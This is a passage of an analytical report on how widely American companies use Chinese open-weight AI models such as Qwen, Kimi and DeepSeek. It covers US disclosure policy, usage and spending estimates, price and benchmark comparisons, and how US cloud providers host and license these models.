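The administration's dislike of regulation explains part of the choice. According to Axios, that dislike ended the 2025 proposals. It still shaped policy in August 2026, when the White House completed a framework for reviewing advanced closed models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Chan interpreted this to mean that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

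But the June order to Anthropic shows that the administration will restrict AI models severely when it sees a threat. The order was the first time the United States applied export controls to a model, and the model was American. A general dislike of regulation therefore cannot fully explain why Chinese developers escaped such restrictions.

Diplomacy explains more of the choice, at least for the Entity List and sanctions. Reuters' sources said the listings had stalled because of tension with Beijing, and Chan predicted in April that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before seeing Xi. Reuters reported the same concern in its account of the disclosure plan. The administration accepted some friction when it tightened the chip rules in November, three days before Trump met Xi. But chip controls limit what Chinese developers can build next, while sanctions on Moonshot would have antagonised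 Beijing without removing K3 from American servers.

Industry opposition probably mattered most for a ban, which would have applied directly to American hosts and users. Companies would dislike a disclosure rule too, but it would let them keep the models and the savings. They would also find it harder to campaign publicly against telling customers what they use than against losing a cheap product.

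Choosing disclosure would not rule out stronger measures later. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a growing push within the administration to combat the spread of Chinese models, and the threats made in July still stand. If companies complied, officials would also learn from their notices where the models are used, which they would need to know to enforce a ban.

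## How widely do American companies use Chinese models?

Nobody has a list of the American companies that use Chinese models. The most detailed figures come from the House committees' investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. The only measures for the rest of the economy are indirect, such as marketplace traffic, download counts and surveys, and their results differ widely. Chinese models account for more than half of the tokens on one popular marketplace, but less than 4 percent of what American companies spend on models.

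### Airbnb's volumes and its statement

Airbnb told the committees that it uses customised versions of Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Reuters mentioned only the customer-service chatbot, but the summaries may affect more people. Airbnb produces three times as many summaries as the chatbot has exchanges, so many of them probably concern guests who dealt only with a human employee, and Qwen may have summarised those guests' phone calls.

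Airbnb's statement in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" can be true even with these volumes. The volumes describe customer support, while the statement covers all of Airbnb's AI activity, and the company did not say whether it was counting tokens, requests, models or dollars.

Suppose that each exchange takes 3,000 tokens and each summary 5,000. The Qwen models would then process about 1.5 billion tokens a day. Suppose also that 1,000 programmers at the company use American coding agents, which reread large amounts of code at every step, and that each programmer's agents process 20 million tokens a day. The American models would then process 20 billion tokens a day, and the Chinese share of the total would be about 7 percent. The Chinese share of spending would be even smaller, because open-weight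 models usually cost less per token. With these invented figures, a company could use Qwen for much of its customer support and truthfully say that it relied overwhelmingly on American models. A guest would learn more from the share of support work that Qwen handles, which Airbnb's statement does not give.

### DoorDash, Thomson Reuters and the time it takes to switch

DoorDash uses a wider range of Chinese models. It told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had also approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash defined non-trivial as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so the 25 families together cost at least $125,000. That is a small sum for a large delivery company, though the actual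 total could be higher. DoorDash presumably uses some of the models to take inventory, which Smalley lists among the three companies' uses of Chinese models.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses to other models almost immediately. The difference is plausible. Engineers can replace a model that only answers separate requests by sending the requests to another model and comparing the results. When the model is part of a larger system, they may also have to repeat its fine-tuning, rewrite its instructions and test every component that relies on its output.

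The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn in their foreword that replacing derivatives of Chinese models can take months of work. DoorDash's answers support this warning for one model but suggest that most uses are much easier to switch to other models. Because DoorDash had a reason to play down its dependence while Congress was investigating it, its six-month estimate for that model is more credible than its reassurance about the other uses.

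Thomson Reuters has not published comparable figures for its retrained version of Qwen. It hosts the model itself, so no marketplace or outside provider can count the requests. The company's statement to Reuters is the main evidence that it uses the model.

These cases do not show how common Chinese models are, because the committees picked companies whose use was already public. Airbnb had said it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). DoorDash's co-founder had talked about Kimi, and an independent developer had discovered the Kimi model behind Composer 2. The House report calls the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

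### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models from many companies. Its *LLM Rankings* orders them by the number of tokens that pass through OpenRouter's own API. Journalists often cite the ranking because it is public and current. Reuters used it to report that the three most popular models in October 2026 were all Chinese.

In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese. Those six handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models led for the 30th week in a row, and DeepSeek models held the top two places. But the Chinese models' volume had fallen by 6.7 percent from the previous week, while the platform's total had grown by 8.2 percent. This implies that their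 share had been about 61 percent a week earlier, so a single week's ranking is a poor guide to how much companies depend on Chinese models.

*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5 to 11 October, with 87 trillion going through Chinese models and 19 trillion through American ones. The other 66 trillion were assigned to neither country, presumably because the national totals cover only the highest-ranked models. The Chinese share that week was therefore at least 50 percent and possibly much higher. The brokerage CLSA put it at about 65 percent for September, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026). Measured in dollars, CLSA's figure was only 30 percent.

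The 172 trillion tokens are only those that passed through OpenRouter, although Chu's article in Global Times describes them as the amount that AI models processed worldwide. The ranking leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, rent models from a large cloud company, or run them on their own servers. It also includes developers all over the world, so it does not show which models American companies use.

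Tokens are also a poor way to count users. Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, account for 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *2026* (2026), a report on business spending from the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. One programmer with several agents can use more tokens than thousands of people asking a chatbot short questions. Some of the traffic may also be trial use, since two of the top five models in early October were preview versions, which developers sometimes give away for a short time.

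Similar doubts apply to the chairmen's claim, in an April letter to Anysphere, that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1 percent of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent at the end of 2025. Nobody counts AI workloads worldwide, so the estimate probably came from a marketplace like OpenRouter. The chairmen were more cautious in their November report, whose first finding was that Chinese models are widely used but that much of the use is hard to track.

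### Downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face

The House report also states that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the leading website for open models. This figure was probably not new when Congress published it in November, since Hugging Face's spring 2026 report had given the same percentage, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that China was winning in open models, and *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) cited the 41 percent again.

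A more recent Hugging Face report, from 14 August, found that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*). This is strong evidence that developers around the world choose Qwen far more often than its American rivals, but much weaker evidence of how many companies use it.

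A model's download count can be far higher or lower than its number of users. An automated system may fetch the same model every time it starts a new server, and a team may download ten models to test them and keep none. Airbnb, by contrast, could have downloaded Qwen once and then used it for millions of customers. Very small models also account for most downloads. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer report, reports that among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. A model as big as Kimi K3 therefore hardly affects the total download count, however much companies use it.

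Derivative counts show how many people have adapted a model and published the result. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), while Alibaba's Qwen team had already claimed more than 300,000 in August. The two probably define a derivative differently. Neither count can include versions that a company keeps private, as Thomson Reuters appears to do.

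Hugging Face's summer report also shows how Chinese models can reach American companies under American names. From January to July 2026, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released were versions of Chinese models. The organisations had fine-tuned them, compressed them, converted them to another format or adapted them to particular chips. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model of that size. Some Chinese models will therefore count as American in any statistic that assigns each model to the organisation that uploaded it.

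### What companies report spending

Surveys give more direct evidence of what American companies use. Morning Consult polled 400 American business decision-makers for Menlo Ventures between 8 and 26 September 2026. Together they were responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Menlo concluded that Chinese models receive 89 percent of what American companies spend on open-source models, a term it uses for mostly open-weight models. Kimi accounts for 61 percent, DeepSeek for 15, GLM for 11 and Qwen for 3. Llama, the most popular American model, has 7 percent, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

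The 89 percent is a share of a small market. Menlo found that open-source models received only 4 percent of companies' spending on models, although they handled 19 percent of the tokens. This is mostly because open models are cheaper, at an average of $0.13 per million tokens compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of tokens would account for about 4 percent of spending. Chinese models' 89 percent share of that would be roughly 3.6 percent of all model spending.

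Their share of tokens is probably much higher. If Chinese models also handle 89 percent of the open-source tokens, they process about 17 percent of all tokens. This estimate is rough, partly because it is unclear whose tokens Menlo counted. 岳 describes the 19 percent as a share of American companies' use, while 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) calls it a share of tokens on a "platform".

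The split between Chinese developers is even less certain. If the survey's respondents spent 4 percent of their $4 billion on open-source models, that is only about $160 million, so a few large buyers could determine whether Kimi or DeepSeek came first. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. Its stake in Anthropic gives it an interest in reporting that closed models receive most of the spending, but it has less obvious reason to exaggerate Kimi's lead over DeepSeek.

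龙 reports that in June 2026, open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests made through Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications. This is well above Menlo's 19 percent, but Vercel counts requests instead of tokens, its customers are mainly software developers, and its figure includes open models from every country.

### Why spending misses most of the use

Menlo's figure measures spending on Chinese models, but when a company rents Kimi or Qwen from an American host, the host collects the payment. The figure therefore does not support the title of 财联社's article, which claims that nearly 90 percent of American companies' open-source spending flows to Chinese companies. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the best-documented users in the country, both told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so their use would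 not appear in trade statistics or the Chinese developers' accounts.

Companies' spending on Chinese models is hard to recognise. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines pays for chips, electricity and engineers, which it would also need for an American model. If it rents computers from a cloud company and installs the model itself, the bill lists computing time and may not mention Qwen. A subscription to Cursor looks like a payment for American software.

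Low prices also hide some of the use. At Menlo's average price for open models, $5,000, DoorDash's threshold, would buy about 38 billion tokens. That is enough for a model to complete more than 12 million tasks at 3,000 tokens each. DoorDash's own costs may be higher or lower than the market price, but it could plausibly have left a heavily used model out of its 25 families because the model was cheap to run.

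The big cloud companies could fill part of this gap. When a customer picks a Chinese model from Amazon's or Microsoft's catalogue, the cloud company knows which model it is, how many tokens the customer uses and how much they pay. But these companies do not appear to publish sales by model or by the developer's country, so totals for cloud spending cannot show how much is spent on Chinese models. Even complete sales figures would leave out models that customers install themselves on rented computers.

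### The range the evidence supports

The most popular Chinese model also differs by measure. DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, Qwen on Hugging Face and Kimi in companies' spending.

| Measure | Chinese share | Who it covers | Leading Chinese developer or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | Developers worldwide who buy through OpenRouter | DeepSeek |
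| Spending on OpenRouter, September 2026 | About 30% | The same developers | Not reported |
| Downloads from Hugging Face, spring 2026 report | 41% | Anyone worldwide, including automated systems | Qwen |
| Tokens in Menlo's estimate, September 2026 | About 17%, if Chinese models' share of open-source tokens matches their share of spending | Probably American companies | Not reported |
| Spending on models in Menlo's survey, September 2026 | About 3.6% | American companies | Kimi |

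The estimates that apply to American companies range from under 4 percent of model spending to about a sixth of tokens. The figures of 41 percent and above cover developers worldwide, so they don't measure use by American companies. The lower figures may well be too low, because a manager who answers a survey knows what the company buys but not necessarily what its engineers have downloaded or what its suppliers have built into their products.

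The disclosure plan depends on how many American companies use at least one Chinese model for any purpose, and none of these measures provides that number. If a company runs downloaded weights on its own servers, outsiders cannot count its requests, and it receives no bill that names the model. A larger survey would help, but managers could report only the use they knew about.

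## Why do companies choose them over American models?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China say in the House report that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, can be customised and perform almost as well as the best American systems. Users mostly give the same reasons. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that lower costs, faster responses and less risk of an AI laboratory launching a competing product attracted him. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told staff to move work to Kimi and GLM, and its chief executive says it halved its AI spending, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Trade Down*.

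However, the price advantage shrank sharply during 2026, and the best American open-weight model is now much closer to its Chinese rivals than it was when the House report came out.

### List prices and one monthly bill

In late October, the American host CoreWeave charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model released in June, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K2.7 Code API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

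Hosts of the same model can differ widely in speed. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) lists 26 hosts of Kimi K3. Two of them, Relace and InferenceNet, charged nearly the same price, but Relace produced 150 tokens a second and InferenceNet produced 7.

Moonshot's newest model has list prices equal to or higher than those of some American models. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot charges $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon's open-weight Ergo costs $1 for input and $3 for output on Amazon Bedrock, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

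DeepSeek V4 Flash is far cheaper than any of these. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* puts the output price of Claude Opus 4.8 at about 89 times Flash's $0.28, but Opus is a flagship model and Flash is a budget one.

Suppose a company's support assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does, and each exchange uses 2,500 input tokens, for instructions, the booking record and the conversation so far, and 500 output tokens. In a 30-day month, the company would pay for 6 billion input tokens and 1.2 billion output tokens across 2.4 million exchanges.

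When many requests begin with the same text, the host can cache its calculations for that text and charge less to reuse them. The last column assumes that 2,000 of the 2,500 input tokens are the same in every exchange and always come from the cache, and that OpenAI and Anthropic match Moonshot's 90 percent discount.

| Model and seller | Input price | Output price | Cached input price | Monthly bill | Bill with caching |
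|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (American, closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 (assumed) | $48,000 | $30,700 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (American, closed) | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 (assumed) | $24,000 | $15,400 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $24,000 | $15,400 |
| Kimi K3 from Relace | $0.65 | $13.00 | $0.45 | $19,500 | $18,500 |
| Ergo from Amazon (American, open-weight) | $1.00 | $3.00 | $0.03 | $9,600 | $4,900 |
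| Kimi K2.7 Code from CoreWeave | $0.60 | $3.00 | $0.12 | $7,200 | $4,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash from DeepSeek | $0.14 | $0.28 | Not included | $1,200 | Not included |

The prices date from October to December 2026, except for DeepSeek's input price, which the podcast Own Your Mind gave in the spring. Ergo costs a third more than Kimi K2.7 Code without caching, but the same with it. Caching hardly helps Relace's customer, because most of that customer's spending is on output.

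Moving this assistant from Opus 5.5 to Kimi K2.7 Code would save about $490,000 a year before caching, a modest sum for a company of Airbnb's size. The savings matter more to companies that run agents, because agents can use far more tokens than a support chat.

### Why cost per finished task is the better measure

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and hosts charge for the working as output. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million output tokens on the testing company's standard tests, compared with a median of 87 million for models in its price range. If the same ratio held in the support assistant, Kimi K3.1 Pro would write about 850 tokens where a typical rival wrote 500. Its monthly bill would be about $32,400, compared with $24,000 for a rival with the same price per token.

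Failed attempts add to the cost. If a model completes a task with probability *p*, and the company tries again after each failure, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. At the uncached prices above, an exchange costs 0.3 cents with Kimi K2.7 Code and 2 cents with Opus 5.5. Kimi would therefore be cheaper per finished task even if it failed five times out of six and Opus never failed.

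But when the assistant cannot solve a customer's problem, the customer usually goes to a human employee. If each such case costs $2, Kimi's saving disappears once it fails in one more exchange per hundred than Opus.

Measured costs per task differ from list prices, and the difference sometimes favors Chinese models. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $2.11 per task on Kimi K3.1 Pro. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task. Its token prices are only twice as high as Kimi's.

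Amazon's Ergo, an American model, is cheaper than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its token prices are at most half of Kimi's, but *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜* (杨, 2026) reports that Amazon found it only about 10 percent cheaper on software tasks, at $1.41 per task. Ergo solved 65.4 percent of Amazon's software tasks at the first attempt, and Kimi solved 58.6 percent. If the costs come from the same tasks, each success cost about $2.16 with Ergo and $2.67 with Kimi. Amazon chose and ran these tests, so they may favour its own model.

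The best evidence against the price argument comes from *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the software company Village. Village estimated the cost per task of hundreds of possible purchases and identified the most capable model at each of 201 budgets. In June that model was open-weight at 41 percent of budgets, but by the end of October the share had fallen to 3 percent. Two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, accounted for most of the change.

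The result depends somewhat on the range of budgets. When Village included much smaller and larger ones, the open-weight share rose to 16 percent. The study used the prices of hosted models, and a company that runs models on its own machines may pay less. The study came out just before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and a month before Amazon released Ergo.

Many companies chose Chinese models when those models compared more favorably with American ones. Airbnb's chief executive praised Qwen's price and speed in October 2025, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). By Village's measure, open-weight models were the best choice at 52 percent of budgets at the end of September 2025. A company that has built its software around a model may keep it after a cheaper one appears.

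### Freedom to customise

Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen to review documents, a job it had previously given to Claude, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The project cost $40 million, according to an opinion article in Yicai Global, *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*. Thomson Reuters probably wanted more than lower token prices if it spent that much on adapting a model.

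Harvey, an OpenAI-backed legal technology company, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet outperforms both Kimi K3 and leading American systems, presumably at legal work. If so, a specialised model can beat a stronger general one at the job it was trained for.

Control over data is another motive. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, finds that businesses accept the higher cost of running Ergo on their own machines in order to keep their data. Kulp likewise found that open-weight models were more popular in highly regulated industries, though still far from the norm in business generally.

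American open-weight models offer the same freedom if their licences allow it, so the choice also depends on how well they perform.

### How close is the performance?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a combined index of tests, and measures the gap in days. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

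The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. In October it had trailed only Opus 5.5, by three points, on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

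An average lag also hides large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published these scores, in percent, when it launched Ergo:

| Model | DeepSWE (software) | AutomationBench-AA (automation) | Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | Amazon's private software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (American, closed) | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (American, closed) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
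| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GLM 5.3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Ergo (American, open-weight) | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small (American, open-weight) | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open (American, open-weight) | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam (American, open-weight) | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats both closed models on DeepSWE but scores more than 20 points below them on Amazon's private tasks. Developers can tune their models to tests they know, so private tests often measure ability better. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The description "near-frontier" is therefore accurate for only some kinds of work.

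The gap may not matter for routine work. An assistant that answers questions about refunds, for example, gains little from a model that is better at science. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours. DoorDash sends only its simpler work to Kimi.

### Does any American model match them?

IANS reports the chairmen's claim that no American developer had matched the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. The main American open-weight models differ considerably:

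- Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family in the hope that customisable AI will sell more of its chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).
- Meta offers Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. The latter trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by more than 20 points on every test in the table.
- Reflection AI, a startup, makes Beam, which scores even lower on most of them.
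- Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, designs its Inkling models for customisation. Inkling 2 Small is better than Ergo at general chat, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).
- Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

The claim was roughly right for large models when the chairmen made it on 20 November, but Ergo weakened it eleven days later. Ergo costs less than Kimi K3.1 Pro, does better on Amazon's private tasks and comes close on two of the other three tests. Its weights are public, although The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns of tradeoffs in its licence. Moonshot also publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence. A company that wants the strongest open-weight model for difficult work would still choose Kimi.

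Even in October, the claim was too broad for very small models. Village found that an open-weight model was the best choice at some budgets, and at nearly all of those the model was either Google's Gemma 4 E4B or one from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

American developers have also been a less dependable source of open models. The Manhattan Institute argues that their open releases are voluntary and one-off, so customers cannot plan around the next one. Village found that a Chinese model had led the open-weight field every day since September 2024. One strong release from Amazon doesn't guarantee a successor, so a company that expects to upgrade every few months may reasonably stay with Qwen or Kimi.

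### Why are Chinese prices low?

The chairmen blame state support and the distillation of American models. They say leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) instead emphasises the models' computational efficiency. Yicai Global's article adds that Chinese firms give away models and earn money from related services.

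State money and distillation can make a model cheaper to develop, but they do not lower what CoreWeave pays for electricity or chips. When an American host sells Kimi K2.7 Code for $3.00 per million output tokens, the low price mainly reflects how much computing the model needs and the fact that the host did not pay to train it. As the Manhattan Institute points out, competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

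Subsidies could explain more of the prices that Chinese developers charge on their own services. DeepSeek temporarily discounted its V4 Pro model by 75 percent in spring 2026, according to Own Your Mind, but companies often use temporary discounts to win customers. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 in the spring and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The higher price suggests that Moonshot is not simply selling as cheaply as possible, but it is consistent with the chairmen's warning that Chinese developers will charge more once customers depend on them.

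American developers can evidently compete on price without releasing their weights, since OpenAI's cheaper models became the best choice at most of the budgets where open-weight models had been. Village suggests that closed laboratories can distil their own strongest models into cheap ones, which is legal and probably easier than copying a competitor's. If Beijing withdrew its support, Chinese developers might release fewer or weaker models, but American hosts could keep selling the existing ones at about the same price.

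## How do US cloud providers sell Chinese models, and who is paid?

When an American business uses a Chinese model on an American cloud, it pays the cloud company. The Chinese developer often receives none of that money, depending on the model's licence and the size of the company hosting it. But Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to negotiate with it, and in September 2026 Chinese media reported that Amazon had agreed to share revenue from the model with Moonshot.

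### From download to invoice

To host Kimi K3, an engineer following Google Cloud's published instructions downloads the weights from Hugging Face, copies them into Google's storage and loads them onto 16 Nvidia chips, which takes at least two machines. Software then divides each calculation between the chips. Answering requests does not involve Moonshot's computers, although Google thanked the company for its close collaboration.

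A customer can do all this itself on rented machines. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* (2026) describes two ways to do it on Amazon's machines. A managed service does this work for the customer, who picks a model by name from the host's catalogue. Baseten, an American inference provider, says in its announcement that a customer's software must include the label "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash" in its requests.

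The host then bills by the token or by the hour. A customer billed by the hour gets reserved capacity, meaning chips that serve no one else, and pays for them even when they are idle. Microsoft's *Enable Fireworks models* lists both options for DeepSeek V3.2, and Fireworks AI recommends reserved capacity for applications with predictable traffic.

Sometimes one American company sells a Chinese model and another runs it. Microsoft sells Kimi K3 through Foundry, its platform for AI models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains that Microsoft handles purchasing, billing and user accounts, while the inference provider Fireworks supplies the computing to run the model.

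### Which Chinese models do the clouds offer?

Amazon Bedrock has the widest choice of Chinese models among the three big clouds' managed services. In February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Coder Next, MiniMax M2.1 and two versions of GLM 4.7. All are Chinese, though the title doesn't identify them as Chinese. AWS's *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced two more in March, and Bedrock added Kimi K3 in September.

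In mid-October, Google Cloud's list of managed models, *Use open models*, included 14 Chinese models, but Google planned to retire 12 of them on 21 October, leaving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.2. Google was also retiring two of the six American language models on the list, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model and Meta's Llama 3.3.

Google seems to be removing older versions more than withdrawing from Chinese AI. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that it added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 14 October, a week before it was due to retire the others. Google also tells customers how to keep running the retired models on machines they rent from it, and it offers Kimi K3 the same way.

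| Service | Chinese models on offer in late 2026 | Who runs them | What the seller says about customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi (including K3), MiniMax, Qwen | Amazon | Amazon does not share it with developers or use it to train models |
| Microsoft Foundry, sold directly | Kimi K2.6 | Microsoft | Microsoft manages the service, with no third party involved |
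| Microsoft Foundry, through Fireworks | DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi (including K3), MiniMax | Fireworks | It leaves Microsoft's systems, and different rules apply |
| Google Cloud, managed | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.2 | Google | Google does not share it with third parties |

Microsoft makes different promises about two Kimi models in its catalogue. Its *Kimi-K2.6* listing describes the older model as "secure and managed by Microsoft". Its *FW-Kimi-K3* listing, for the newer one, warns that Fireworks is a "Non-Microsoft Product", that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems, and that Foundry's commitments about where data stays do not apply. The data still goes to an American company, but customers who chose Microsoft for its data rules would need to read the listing carefully.

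Amazon says it runs Bedrock's models entirely on infrastructure that AWS operates. Google stores data in the region the customer selects, but warns that it may process the data elsewhere.

Smaller American providers, including Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, also serve Chinese models, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026), a Fortune commentary of 21 November. The commentary reports that at least 16 inference providers with headquarters outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, V4.1 Flash. The chipmaker Nvidia added another Chinese model, Kimi K3, to its trial service for developers in August (NVIDIA, 2026).

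### What do the licences require?

Under a permissive licence, such as the widely used MIT licence, anyone may run, change or sell the software without paying its author. The main condition is that copies include the author's copyright notice. A host that sells a model's answers does not distribute copies of the weights, so its customers may never see that notice. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 on permissive terms, so an American host owes it nothing, however much the host earns from the model.

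Kimi K3's licence is stricter. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* says it requires some companies that sell access to models as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The requirement applies if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, so a company the size of Amazon could not avoid it by hosting K3 through a small subsidiary. Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2 asked the makers of very successful products only to credit the model.

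The K3 licence lets a company of any size use K3 internally without an agreement. Companies also don't need an agreement for end-user products in which K3 powers a particular feature, because the licence doesn't count these as model services. Harvey, which built its Tenet model on K3, would probably qualify for this second exemption if it sells Tenet only as part of its software for lawyers.

It is less clear what a cloud company owes when it only rents out machines. A customer that installs K3 on Google's chips for its own use is exempt, and Google is selling computing time rather than access to a model. The exemptions suggest that Google would owe Moonshot nothing. Google leaves the matter to customers, and its instructions say that they should read the licence and make sure they comply.

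### How did the Kimi K3 talks end?

Reuters reported in late August that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting K3. According to China Economic Review's summary of the report, *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3-related services, in line with the terms it had outlined to other major customers. An agreement could be the first big revenue-sharing deal between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud provider.

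Moonshot and the US clouds both had reasons to negotiate. Most companies would struggle to run a model as large as K3 themselves, according to analysts cited by China Money Network (2026), so the big clouds could be Moonshot's main way of reaching business customers abroad. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said in People's Daily's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 would help the clouds keep customers and make fuller use of their servers. The article also lists the issues that were still unresolved: how to split the revenue, access to data, and how to audit the number of tokens used.

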